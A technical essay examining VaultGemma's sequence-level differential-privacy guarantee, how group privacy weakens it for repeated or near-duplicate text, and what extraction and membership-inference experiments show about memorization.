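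Google defined the unit of VaultGemma's guarantee as a sequence after sampling and packing, so this problem arises only when somebody tries to turn that guarantee into one about documents. The technical report does not give the rule for placing the cuts, so an outsider can count the sequences that a document touches but cannot prove that the other sequences would stay the same.

### What a document-level guarantee requires

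A developer who wants to promise something about whole documents has to make the document the unit from the start. This takes four things:

1. All samplings of a document have to count as the same record, whether the mixture includes it once or seven times.
2. Other documents must not affect how the pipeline cuts a document or what shares its sequence, unless the accounting allows for it.
3. There has to be a limit on the document's total influence at each step. The developer can draw whole documents, combine the gradients of all their pieces and clip the result once. Alternatively, the developer can limit each document to k sequences and add enough noise to hide k changes.
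4. The privacy accounting has to use the number of documents and the probability of drawing a document, not a sequence.

Beam's developers select documents before splitting them, so that a long document is not more likely to be selected because it has more pieces. They do this to control the mix of data, but a document-level privacy guarantee needs the same order of steps.

Treating a whole document as one record leaves fewer records, and clipping removes part of what each could contribute. *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024) compares sentence-level and document-level privacy for machine translation of conversations. A sentence-level record was one utterance of at most 64 to 128 tokens, and a document-level record was a whole conversation of up to 1,700 tokens. The document-level model mostly repeated a sentence until it reached the maximum length. A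 web corpus has far more documents than a translation dataset, so the loss in quality should be smaller there, but those experiments do not show by how much.

In their 2025 guide, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues think example-level guarantees for text have limited meaning in most real applications. They observe that most papers on private synthetic text do not discuss the unit of privacy, which suggests that those papers protect single examples. An example's contents then depend on how the developers divided the text. In a set of Wikipedia articles, for instance, an example could be a whole article or a paragraph. They prefer user-level or larger units and ask developers to publish any compromises along with the data.

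The guide calls ε values up to 1 strong and values up to 10 reasonable, but those labels apply to a user-level guarantee, or to an example-level one in which each person contributes at most one example. VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 therefore falls in the reasonable range only for someone whose text occupies a single sequence. For anyone else, the ε for all their sequences together should be compared with the guide's scale.

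The guide also discusses an ideal unit, proposed by Brown and others, in which neighbouring datasets differ in one secret, wherever it occurs. This is close to what the patient wants because it would cover her diagnosis in every copy and in the blogger's paraphrase. The guide considers it unrealistic for now, because software would have to recognise what counts as a secret and where it begins and ends. A document-level guarantee is achievable, but it treats the forum's page and the three verbatim copies as four documents.

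### How Google and others describe the guarantee

The formal statement in the technical report covers one sequence at a time, after sampling and packing. In the introduction, the developers describe the benefit more broadly, as a model not overly influenced by "any single document or user's data". The formal statement does not support that claim for a document that spans several sequences or a user who wrote several documents.

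The announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, is the clearest of Google's public descriptions. Sinha and McKenna define the sequence and say that user-level privacy would be a better choice where data map clearly to users. They overstate the strength of the guarantee once, when they write informally that responses will be "statistically similar" to those of a model that never trained on the sequence. That is probably true for most sequences, but it does not follow from ε = 2.

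Other descriptions do not define the unit. On the download page, *vaultgemma-1b*, Google gives ε and δ and promises to limit what the model can reveal about "any single training example", but does not explain that an example is a 1,024-token sequence. A hospital deciding whether to use the model could easily take "example" to mean a web page or a patient's file. On its *VaultGemma* page, Google DeepMind calls the guarantee sequence-level but does not define a sequence. It also advertises custom models that are "private by design". Training a custom model on new data without differential privacy would give that data no such guarantee, whatever Google did with the original corpus.

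VaultGemma's guarantee is that blanking out any one 1,024-token sequence, after sampling and packing, changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 7.4, apart from a very small δ. The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI* made a stronger claim, that confidential documents in the training data could not, in theory, be reconstructed later. The guarantee limits changes in probability but does not make reconstruction impossible, and it applies to sequences rather than whole documents. Diwan and colleagues have since extracted passages that repeat in public training text.

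## Exact copies: how the guarantee weakens with repetition

The patient's letter appears word for word on four sites. Suppose each copy falls in a different training sequence, so the letter takes up four records, and the guarantee is ε = 2 per record. The guarantee is much weaker for the patient, whose letter takes up all four records, than for the forum owner, whose site holds only one of them.

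The forum owner wants to know whether the company used the forum's copy. This means comparing two datasets that both contain the other three copies and differ only in the forum's, so no test can have an advantage above 0.76. That limit would be the same if there were three hundred other copies. The patient wants to know whether the letter was in the data at all, so she has to compare a dataset with four copies to one with none. The definition of differential privacy directly covers only datasets that differ in one record, but it implies a weaker limit, known as group privacy, for datasets that differ in four.

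Group privacy depends on k, the number of records that contain the text. This can be smaller than the number of times the text occurs. If a page repeats the patient's phone number thirty times within one 1,024-token sequence, k is 1, and DP-SGD clips the gradient of all thirty occurrences together.

### From no copies to k copies

Take a series of datasets D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k, identical except that D_j contains j copies of the letter. Each dataset differs from the next in one record, so the definition applies to every step. For any set of models S, let p_j be the probability that training on D_j produces a model in S. Then:

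p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ

p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

p₃ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ ≤ e^(3ε) · p₀ + (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε)) · δ

Each step multiplies everything so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After k steps the factor in front of p₀ is e^(kε), and the δ terms form a geometric series that adds up to

δ_k = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

An (ε, δ) guarantee for one record is therefore a (kε, δ_k) guarantee for k records. Putting kε into the formula for the advantage, with δ = 0, gives these caps on any test for whether the letter was in the data at all:

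| Copies (k) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.245 | 0.462 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.149 | 0.635 | 0.905 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.848 | 0.987 | 0.9999 |
| 7 | 0.336 | 0.941 | 0.998 | above 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.987 | 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

The cap depends only on the product kε, where k is the number of copies, so ten copies at ε = 0.1 have the same cap as one copy at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee still gives meaningful protection to a person whose text appears ten times, but at ε = 2 it gives almost none after two copies.

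The δ term grows even faster. If Google sampled a short letter into VaultGemma's training mixture seven times, the maximum, and each copy fell within a single sequence, the guarantee for all seven copies is ε = 14 with δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 190,000 times the original δ. With twelve copies δ_k reaches 0.46, and with thirteen it exceeds 1, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. Another common expression, k · e^(kε) · δ, is simpler but looser. Ganesh (2024) cites it in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* as the best general conversion before his own work. For seven copies it gives a δ of about 9 × 10⁻⁴, some 45 times larger than the 2 × 10⁻⁵ above.

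### Why two copies at ε = 2 are not quite one record at ε = 4

The caps in the table are valid, but no procedure can reach them for two or more copies. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, proved this for δ = 0 and found the exact limits.

With two copies, for example, no test can reach the cap of 0.964. It would have to answer "present" in 1.8% of runs without the letter and 98.2% of runs with both copies. The dataset with one copy neighbours both of these datasets. It would have to lead to the answer "present" in at most 13.3% of runs (7.4 × 1.8%) to be close enough to the first and at least 86.7% to be close enough to the second, which is impossible. The highest possible advantage is 0.86, which can be reached with probabilities such as 6.8%, 50% and 93.2% for zero, one and two copies.

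The exact limit for k copies is 1 − e^(−kε/2) when k is even and 1 − 2e^(−(k−1)ε/2) / (e^ε + 1) when k is odd, which for a single copy is the usual cap. The correction is noticeable at small ε. For example, ten copies at ε = 0.1 have a limit of 0.39 instead of 0.46. It makes little difference for the patient, whose four copies at ε = 2 have a limit of 0.98 instead of 0.999.

Repetition also quickly makes confident accusations possible. At ε = 2, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can detect a single record at most 7.4% of the time. That limit rises to 55% if the letter has two copies and 94% if it has three. Evidence from the model can multiply the odds that the letter was in the data by up to e^(kε), where k is the number of copies. Someone who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the letter was in the data could become 97% sure if it had four copies, compared with 6.9% if it had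 one.

Che and colleagues also describe a procedure that reaches the exact limit for every k, so no tighter limit can hold for all differentially private procedures. It counts the copies of the letter and publishes the count with random noise from a particular distribution. In a simulation with ε = 1 and two copies, they measured an advantage of 0.631, compared with an exact limit of 0.632 and a cap of 0.762 from the simple formula. But training a language model is very different from publishing a noisy count, and a sharper analysis exists for DP-SGD.

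### One Gaussian step

The group privacy bound uses only ε and δ. DP-SGD adds noise from a normal distribution, and using that fact gives a tighter bound.

Consider the simplest case, a single step of private training that uses the whole dataset. Each record's clipped gradient can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC. The ratio μ = 1/σ measures how strongly one record shows through the noise. An adversary who knows everything except whether the record was used sees, in effect, a number drawn from one of two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The best test is to answer "member" when the number lies past the midpoint, and its advantage is

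2Φ(μ/2) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose the dataset contains k copies of the letter. They all have the same gradient, so together they shift the sum by up to kC, and the advantage becomes 2Φ(kμ/2) − 1. Exact copies are the worst case for a group of k records, because the gradients of different records usually point in different directions and partly cancel.

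With μ = 0.5, this step is differentially private with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The true advantage and the cap from group privacy are far apart:

| Copies | Shift in standard deviations | Best possible advantage | Cap from ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.999 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.92 | no limit |
| 10 | 5 | 0.99 | no limit |

The gap exists because ε and δ describe rare outcomes, while the advantage depends mostly on ordinary runs. Once in many thousands of runs, the result is extreme enough to be very strong evidence for one dataset, and ε has to be large enough to allow for such runs. For the same reason, the four copies together have an ε of about 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵, although the best test for them has an advantage of only 0.68. Reaching near-certainty takes about ten copies here, whereas the cap from ε allows it after two or three.

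For the forum owner's question, the advantage stays at 0.20 however many other copies there are, because adding the forum's copy always moves the centre of the bell curve by half a standard deviation. That assumes the adversary knows exactly how many other copies there are. Suppose instead that a hundred other sites have the letter and a separate coin toss decides whether the company includes each site's copy. The number of other copies then typically varies by about five either way. This variation hides the forum's copy better than the noise does, and the advantage falls to about 0.07.

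### Copies in different batches

Real training takes many steps and draws a random batch for each one, so four copies of a letter rarely appear in the same batch. A good analysis should account for this.

Ganesh worked out how to compute the privacy loss when a record has k copies. If each copy enters a batch independently with probability q, the number of copies in the batch has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. In the worst case, each copy in the batch shifts the gradient sum by C, so the adversary has to distinguish plain noise from a mixture of bell curves centred at 0, C, 2C and so on up to kC. An accounting program can compute the privacy loss of this mixture and add it up over all the steps. The technique comes from *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023), which sketches the application to groups in an appendix.

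The result is tight for an adversary who sees the model after every step, because the privacy loss reaches the bound on some datasets. In Ganesh's example, the k sensitive records all have the same gradient, as exact copies do. He conjectures that publishing only the final model improves the guarantee little or not at all for models such as neural networks.

Ganesh compared the two methods for a training run of 2,000 steps in which each record had a 1% chance of entering a batch. With his method, ε grew almost in proportion to the group size k, even at values around 50, while with the usual conversion it grew exponentially. At one noise level (σ = 1), Google's software for the usual conversion returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, because the conversion needs a single-record δ too small for the program to compute accurately. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling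 and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) has since extended the analysis to other kinds of noise and to groups whose members decide separately whether to contribute. The patient's question is Ganesh's special case, in which the data contain either all the copies or none.

Google did not publish VaultGemma's sampling rate, as Dreben points out in *Two numbers from VaultGemma*, but it can be estimated roughly. Each batch held about 518,000 of the mixture's roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering any given batch. At that rate, the chance that two of the four copies ever share a batch during the whole run is about one in a thousand.

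When there are many steps and each record rarely enters a batch, a whole training run reveals about as much as one full-batch Gaussian step with

μ = q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where T is the number of steps. For VaultGemma, with σ of about 0.61, μ comes to about 0.047. Because the copies almost never meet, k copies behave like one record that enters batches k times as often, and the strength is again kμ. That gives these estimates:

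| Copies in separate sequences | Approximate best possible advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

The figures depend on the assumed sampling rate. They otherwise assume the worst case, in which every copy's gradient has the full length C, all the gradients point the same way, and the adversary sees every intermediate model. An adversary with only the published model should do worse. These figures are still much better for the patient than the guarantee itself, which allows the adversary an advantage of about 0.98 with four copies. With a hundred copies, even this sharper analysis guarantees practically no protection.

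Google could produce a rigorous version of this table by running Ganesh's method on its own settings. Until then, anyone relying on the published ε and δ has only the group-privacy limits.

### Repetition in models without privacy

Models trained without differential privacy have no such limits, and repetition strongly affects how often they reproduce training text. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often 100-character strings from the training data appeared. Strings that occurred ten times in the data were generated about 1,000 times as often as strings that occurred once. If models reproduced text in proportion to its frequency, the ratio would be ten.

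They then tested three methods of picking out memorized strings from the generated text. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the best method found up to 60% of strings with many copies in the training data but only 10% of strings that occurred once. The makers of their datasets, OpenWebText and C4, had already removed duplicate web pages, but millions of 400-character passages still occurred ten times or more, and some tens of thousands of times.

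A differential privacy guarantee could rule out a jump of this size if ε were small enough. Datasets with one copy and ten copies differ by nine copies, so the probability of producing the text can rise by at most a factor of e^(9ε), ignoring δ. That factor stays below 1,000 only if ε is below about 0.77. At ε = 2, it is e^18, or about 66 million. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* warns in its closing discussion, without giving numbers, that copies can have a large combined effect on a model even under a strong guarantee.

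### Varying the number of copies under DP-SGD

Several teams have added text to training data a chosen number of times and then fine-tuned a language model on it with differential privacy. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) describe the most detailed experiment in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They took 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with the text that preceded it, and added them to a set of 75,000 training examples. Each appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, and each copy was a separate record. After training, they gave the model the preceding text and checked whether it produced the address or number.

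They trained four small models in three ways: normally, with gradient clipping but no noise, and with full DP-SGD at ε = 5. The table gives the share of secrets that each model revealed:

| Model | 10 copies, normal training | 50 copies, normal training | 50 copies, clipping only | 50 copies, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
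| Gemma 3 1B | 1.1% | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% |

The secrets differed at each frequency, so the researchers also ran the experiment on Gemma 2 with the same 50 secrets at every frequency. The model revealed none of them after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten, which leaves little doubt that repetition caused the increase.

Clipping alone delayed extraction in some models but did not prevent it. With noise added, none of the four models revealed any secret at any frequency, even when the researchers sampled ten answers for each secret. The formal guarantee does not explain this result, because with 50 copies at ε = 5, kε is 250 and group privacy places no limit on what the model may reveal.

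The private models had also learned less of everything, which may help explain the zeros. On a three-choice test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping alone to 47% with DP-SGD. VaultGemma's fell from 64% to 32%, which is no better than guessing. A model that has barely learned its main task is unlikely to have learned a phone number from its training data. Noor and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might find leaks that theirs missed.

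The VaultGemma row shows the risk of fine-tuning that model without differential privacy. In a further experiment with settings tuned for each model, normal fine-tuning made VaultGemma reveal 96% of secrets that appeared ten times and 4% of those that appeared once.

Two other experiments had similar results. Che and colleagues planted texts up to eight times each in the fine-tuning data of a smaller model, Pythia-410m. They measured memorization, on a scale from 0 to 1, as how much training on a text improved the model's prediction of it. Without privacy, memorization rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight. With ε anywhere from 0.05 to 16, it never exceeded 0.006. They note, however, that only eight of their 28 combinations of ε and k had a limit tight enough for the results to reveal a violation of the guarantee. *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language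 Models* (Downey, Dai and colleagues, 2022) inserted 50 invented sensitive sentences between 32 and 256 times each into a set of Reddit posts, and also found that private fine-tuning reliably prevented a small model from completing them.

All three experiments concern fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains briefly on a small dataset. No published experiment appears to vary the number of copies while pretraining a language model with DP-SGD. The evidence for pretraining consists of tests run on VaultGemma after it was trained.

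### Two extraction tests on VaultGemma

Google's test found no memorization in about a million training passages, even counting near-copies in which up to 10% of the tokens differed. *VaultGemma* reports that every non-private Gemma model showed some memorization. The result is good evidence that typical passages aren't memorized, but it is weaker evidence about unusual ones. If the passages were a random sample, finding none in a million is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per million. A corpus of 13 trillion tokens has about 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so up to about 390,000 of them could be extractable.

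Diwan and colleagues looked where memorization was most likely. Their 14,460 repeated passages came from a public benchmark for extraction attacks. Each had 100 tokens, and its first 50 always had the same continuation in the Pile. The continuation could not be a simple repetition of a few words, and it had to be one that a model can generate from some prompt. The table gives the share of passages that each model completed, depending on how much of the continuation could differ from the original:

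| Tokens that could differ | VaultGemma 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 10.7% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Under 5% | 9.8% | 14.6% | 13.3% | 16.5% |
| Under 10% | 12.7% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 21.2% |
| Under 20% | 18.1% | 24.2% | 23.2% | 27.2% |

With five attempts per passage and some randomness in the output, the exact rate rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. With a longer continuation of 75 tokens, VaultGemma's rate fell to 4.3%. In a separate test, the researchers gave VaultGemma 200 short prompts, such as "Email address of" followed by a common first name. Two answers contained details that matched real people. The researchers do not treat these matches as proper evidence of memorization because they cannot check the training data.

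The 7.6% has several weaknesses as a measure of what repetition does under DP-SGD:

- Nobody outside Google can confirm that these passages were in VaultGemma's training data, or how often.
- There is no comparison with similar passages that the model never saw, so the share it would complete anyway is unknown. Some of the passages are boilerplate, which a model might predict from general knowledge of the format. That explanation does not work for every case. One of the passages contains a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that looks random, and VaultGemma produced the second half from the first. It must have learned that string somewhere.
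- The benchmark selects passages that models tend to reproduce, so the rate says little about ordinary text with five copies.
- The comparison with other models mixes several differences. Gemma 2 2B is larger. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size, but Meta trained it on other data. VaultGemma is also a weaker model in general, comparable to the non-private models of about five years earlier, so it would probably complete fewer passages of any kind. Its exact rate is about 30% lower than Gemma 2 2B's, and private training may have protected these particular passages by less than that.

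Even so, strings like the hash make it very likely that VaultGemma memorized some repeated text.

Neither test contradicts the formal guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. If each of the 14,460 passages had been in only one sequence, a completion rate of 7.6% would still be within ε = 2 if models not trained on that sequence completed about 1% of the passages, because the guarantee allows a factor of 7.4. With two copies in separate sequences, a rate of 0.14% in models trained on neither would be enough. Without the comparison group, no one can tell whether the true rate in such models is higher or lower than this. Google's zero does not confirm the guarantee either, since many models with no guarantee would also reproduce very little text that appeared once in their training data.

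The more informative estimate here, from VaultGemma's noise, is that training on a passage in a single sequence can raise the chance of reproducing it by at most about two percentage points. An average of 7.6% therefore means that the model could predict some of the passages without training on them, or that many of them were in more than one sequence. Both are plausible for text that web pages copy from one another.

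Dreben also concludes that the two results are compatible with each other and with ε ≤ 2. He argues that developers should name the tests they accept as evidence before they see any results, so that neither side can dismiss an unwelcome result by objecting to the method. He adds that extraction tests can reveal leakage but cannot measure ε. The stronger audits that could measure it for VaultGemma require planting text before pretraining, which only Google could have done.

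## Paraphrases and near-copies

Four of the five pages with the patient's letter are identical. The fifth, the blogger's, keeps the patient's name and diagnosis but changes the wording. Many texts on the web fall between these cases, such as a news agency's story that fifty papers run with small edits. A near-copy usually adds less to what a model memorizes than an exact copy, but it weakens the formal guarantee by just as much, because the guarantee depends on how many records change, not on what they contain.

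### Finding near-copies

Software usually looks for near-copies by comparing short runs of tokens. Take two versions of a sentence, and suppose again that each word is one token:

- Her biopsy was positive and she starts treatment on Monday
- Her biopsy was positive and she starts chemotherapy on Monday

Each version has ten tokens, which make six 5-grams, or runs of five tokens. Three of the 5-grams, such as "Her biopsy was positive and", occur in both versions. The other three in each version contain the changed word. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number of distinct 5-grams in the two together, here 3/9, or 0.33.

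One changed word alters up to five 5-grams, so the similarity falls much faster than the share of words in common. A 200-token letter has 196 5-grams. Changing one word in the middle lowers the similarity to 0.95, changing five scattered words lowers it to 0.77, and changing ten lowers it to 0.59. The blogger's paraphrase may share no 5-grams with the letter, which would make the similarity 0.

Comparing every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function gives each 5-gram a number that looks random but is always the same for that 5-gram, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across two documents is equally likely to come from any of their distinct 5-grams, and the documents have the same minimum exactly when that 5-gram occurs in both. The chance that their minimums match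 is therefore their Jaccard similarity, the fraction of their distinct 5-grams that occur in both. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature, and comparing signatures is much faster than comparing texts.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, gave each document a signature of 9,000 numbers, divided into 450 groups of 20. They treated two documents as a possible match if at least one whole group agreed. Two documents with similarity s become a possible match with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is 99.5% at s = 0.8, 30% at s = 0.7 and about 1% at s = 0.59. This step would almost always miss a version of the letter with ten scattered changes, although 95% of its words are the original ones. The researchers then kept only the possible matches that were also more than 80% alike, measured by the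 edits needed to turn one text into the other.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" reports that 3.04% of the documents in C4, a public collection of web pages, were near-duplicates, as were 13.63% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The makers of both collections had already tried to remove duplicates. Many of the near-duplicates in RealNews were the same article on several news sites. In C4, many were computer-generated pages, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates. Most clusters of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 documents each, and the largest had 250,933.

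### Which records belong to the group

Group privacy is derived by changing one record at a time, and differential privacy covers every such change, whatever the record contains. *Private Uniform Language Generation* (2026) notes that the guarantee extends to datasets with repeated entries. The derivation does not require the records to resemble one another, so the limit is the same for five copies of the letter, four copies and a paraphrase, or five unrelated pages.

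Counting the blogger's page therefore raises the limits for the patient. The highest possible advantage of a test for whether the letter was in the data rises from 0.98 to 0.996 at ε = 2, and from 0.18 to 0.22 at ε = 0.1. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy in systems that look up documents to answer questions, applies the same conversion to people who appear in up to m documents.

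DP-SGD seems to allow a tighter limit when the records differ. In one batch, five identical gradients of length C shift the sum by 5C, but five gradients of that length at right angles to one another shift it by only about 2.2C. A paraphrase's gradient probably aligns only partly with the original's. The privacy accounting can't use this to tighten the limit, though, because the guarantee has to hold for every dataset, including one in which all the gradients point the same way.

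For a private document, the group must contain every record that would be different if the document had never existed. The patient's group includes the five pages and any forum reply that mentions her diagnosis. It excludes a page about the same disease by someone who never saw the letter, however similar the wording. The group is defined this broadly because, as *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) explains, private information in text can extend beyond one record, be spread over several people's writing, and concern someone who wrote none of it. Tschantz and colleagues quote a related criticism by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who argue that one record can hold all the evidence of a person's participation only if the records are independent.

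A search for near-duplicates does not find this group. It matches two flight advertisements from the same template, although each would exist without the other, and it misses the blogger's paraphrase. For syndicated news, the near-duplicates and the group are nearly the same, because all the versions come from one story. In general, even the developer does not know the size of the group. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a similar limit on removing duplicates. It finds that models trained on a deduplicated C4 memorize less, but explains that removal is never exhaustive because "duplicate" has several valid definitions.

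### Four versions of the training data

Liu and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of one record from the effect of its near-copies. They call the near-copies of a record its family, and leave identical copies out. The record can be in the training data or not, and so can the family, which gives four cases:

| | Family absent | Family present |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record absent | Neither | Family only |
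| Exact record present | Record only | Both |

Three comparisons between these cases matter:

- Standard inference compares "record only" with "neither". Most membership tests assume this situation.
- Family inference compares "family only" with "neither". It measures text presence when the exact record is missing.
- Residual inference compares "both" with "family only". It measures what the exact record adds once its near-copies are there, which is the forum owner's question.

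An auditor normally sets a test's threshold using models trained on neither the record nor its family. If the test flags 1% of records on those models, the auditor reports a false-positive rate of 1%. But a record is also absent in the "family only" case, and the threshold does not limit false positives there. Suppose one absent record in ten has a family in the data, and the test flags 99.7% of those. The true false-positive rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7% ≈ 10.9%.

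### What ε allows with a family present

Differential privacy would limit this error, although Liu and colleagues do not derive the limit. Suppose the family has m records and training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0. Let A be the set of models for which the test answers "member", and let α be the probability of A when neither the record nor the family is in the data. Going from "neither" to "family only" changes m records, so by group privacy

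Pr[A with the family only] ≤ e^(mε) · α.

The standard and residual comparisons each change one record, so their limit is ε, whatever the size of the family. With α = 1%, these are the highest possible false-positive rates once the family is in the data:

| Records in the family (m) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 55% |
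| 4 | 1.5% | 7.4% | 55% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 55% | 99.2% | above 99.99% |

Where the formula gives more than 100%, the table also uses the second inequality for tests, applied one record at a time. With eight near-copies, an auditor can still roughly trust the threshold at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 2 there is effectively no limit on the rate. Keeping the rate below 5% for eight near-copies requires an ε of about 0.2 or less.

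With a small ε, these percentages limit both how often the forum owner falsely accuses the developer and how often the patient's letter is correctly detected.

### Experiments on news and Wikipedia

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues took 200 passages of 256 tokens from CC-News, a collection of web news articles. Each passage had natural near-copies, mostly with a Jaccard similarity between 0.5 and 1. They added 100 passages without near-copies as controls. They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, 128 times, and included the near-copies in half of the runs. In every run, they decided at random whether to include each exact passage. Researchers call such models shadow models and use them to learn what scores to expect when they know whether a passage was in the training data.

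The researchers used the shadow models to set a separate threshold for each passage, with a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. This test flagged 99.70% of absent passages when the family was in the data, compared with 61.01% for a simpler test with one threshold for all passages. The separate thresholds probably do worse because each sits just beyond the scores that its passage gets without training, so a small shift crosses it. The controls suggest that the thresholds were otherwise sound, since at a nominal rate of 5%, the simpler test flagged only 1.2% of absent passages without near-copies.

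They found the same pattern with GPT-2 and passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained 96 models and tested 56 passages that had near-copies. The test was set to flag 1% of passages absent from the training data, but it flagged 1.40% of them without the near-copies and 81.00% with them.

Changing the score did not solve the problem. The next table gives the share of absent CC-News passages that each test flagged at a nominal 5% when the family was in the data:

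| Score | Absent passages flagged |
|---|---|
| Loss, a threshold for each passage | 99.7% |
| Loss, one threshold for all | 88% |
| Loss, one threshold for all, repeated run | 98% |
| Min-K%, the loss on the least likely 20% of tokens | 97% |
| Min-K++, a refinement of Min-K% | 82% |
| EZ-MIA, a test designed for fine-tuned models | 63% |
| Loss minus the average loss on paraphrases of the passage | 58% |

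The test that uses paraphrases has the lowest rate because it partly corrects for how predictable the content is. But the near-copies make the passage's exact wording easier to predict and barely change how predictable its paraphrases are, so most of the shift remains. The correction also makes the test much worse at recognising the exact passage when its family is present.

To compare the three kinds of inference, Liu and colleagues used the AUC, which is the probability that a random case with the item present scores higher than a random case without it. Blind guessing has an AUC of 0.5. With δ = 0, a differential privacy guarantee limits the AUC to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the same number as the best rate of correct guesses in the coin game. The last column gives this limit at ε = 2, for a family of eight:

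| Comparison on CC-News | Measured AUC, no privacy | Highest AUC at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inference | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Family inference | 0.98 | above 0.9999 |
| Residual inference | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The family was easier to detect than the exact record, but the exact record still left a trace of its own. In another experiment, a test for a ninth identical copy of a passage had an advantage of 0.74 even though the other eight were always in the data. This agrees with the calculation for one Gaussian step, in which the forum's copy shifts the result by the same amount however many other copies there are, provided the adversary knows how many. With image classifiers, however, tests could barely detect whether the exact picture was in the data once its near-copies were.

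All three measured AUCs fall within the limits for ε = 2, although these models had no privacy protection. A guarantee of ε = 2 would still rule out the test's most confident results. Without the family, the test flagged passages in the training data about 62 times as often as absent ones, and ε = 2 allows a ratio of at most 7.4.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned these text models without differential privacy and used DP-SGD only for image classifiers, so the text results do not show how much clipping and noise would reduce the effect of a family. Repeating the four-case design on a privately trained language model would show how much of the permitted error occurs in practice.

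### Auditors with incomplete knowledge

An auditor who knows the whole family can include it when training the shadow models and set the threshold accordingly. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the auditor knows only part of a family of eight, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%:

| Near-copies the auditor knows | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 70% | 99% |
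| 2 of 8 | 19% | 84% |
| 4 of 8 | 6% | 56% |
| 8 of 8 | 5% | 50% |

The threshold became roughly correct only when the auditor knew half the family, and few auditors could find that many versions of a text on the open web. A single threshold for all passages, set high enough for the "family only" case, cut the worst false-positive rate from 88% to 5%. But the test then found none of the passages that were in the data without their families, compared with 34% before.

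The researchers recommend that an auditor who cannot exclude near-copies should give no verdict on the exact record and report only whether the family was present. Others have similarly proposed defining membership so that texts close in meaning to a training record also count as members. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, show that this looser definition does not make the tests reliable if someone can tamper with the training data. By adding chosen texts to the data, they made existing tests perform well below random guessing. The strong results for family presence on CC-News therefore apply to data that nobody has manipulated.

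### Near-copies that survive deduplication

Developers often remove one of two documents when their Jaccard similarity is 0.8 or more. Five scattered changes are enough to bring a 200-token letter below this cutoff. Liu and colleagues deduplicated the CC-News data this way and fine-tuned the model again, but the test still flagged passages that were absent from the training data. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, it flagged 92% of absent passages whose closest near-copy had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. It also flagged between 66% and 71% of absent passages whose closest near-copies the researchers had deleted, because more distant versions remained.

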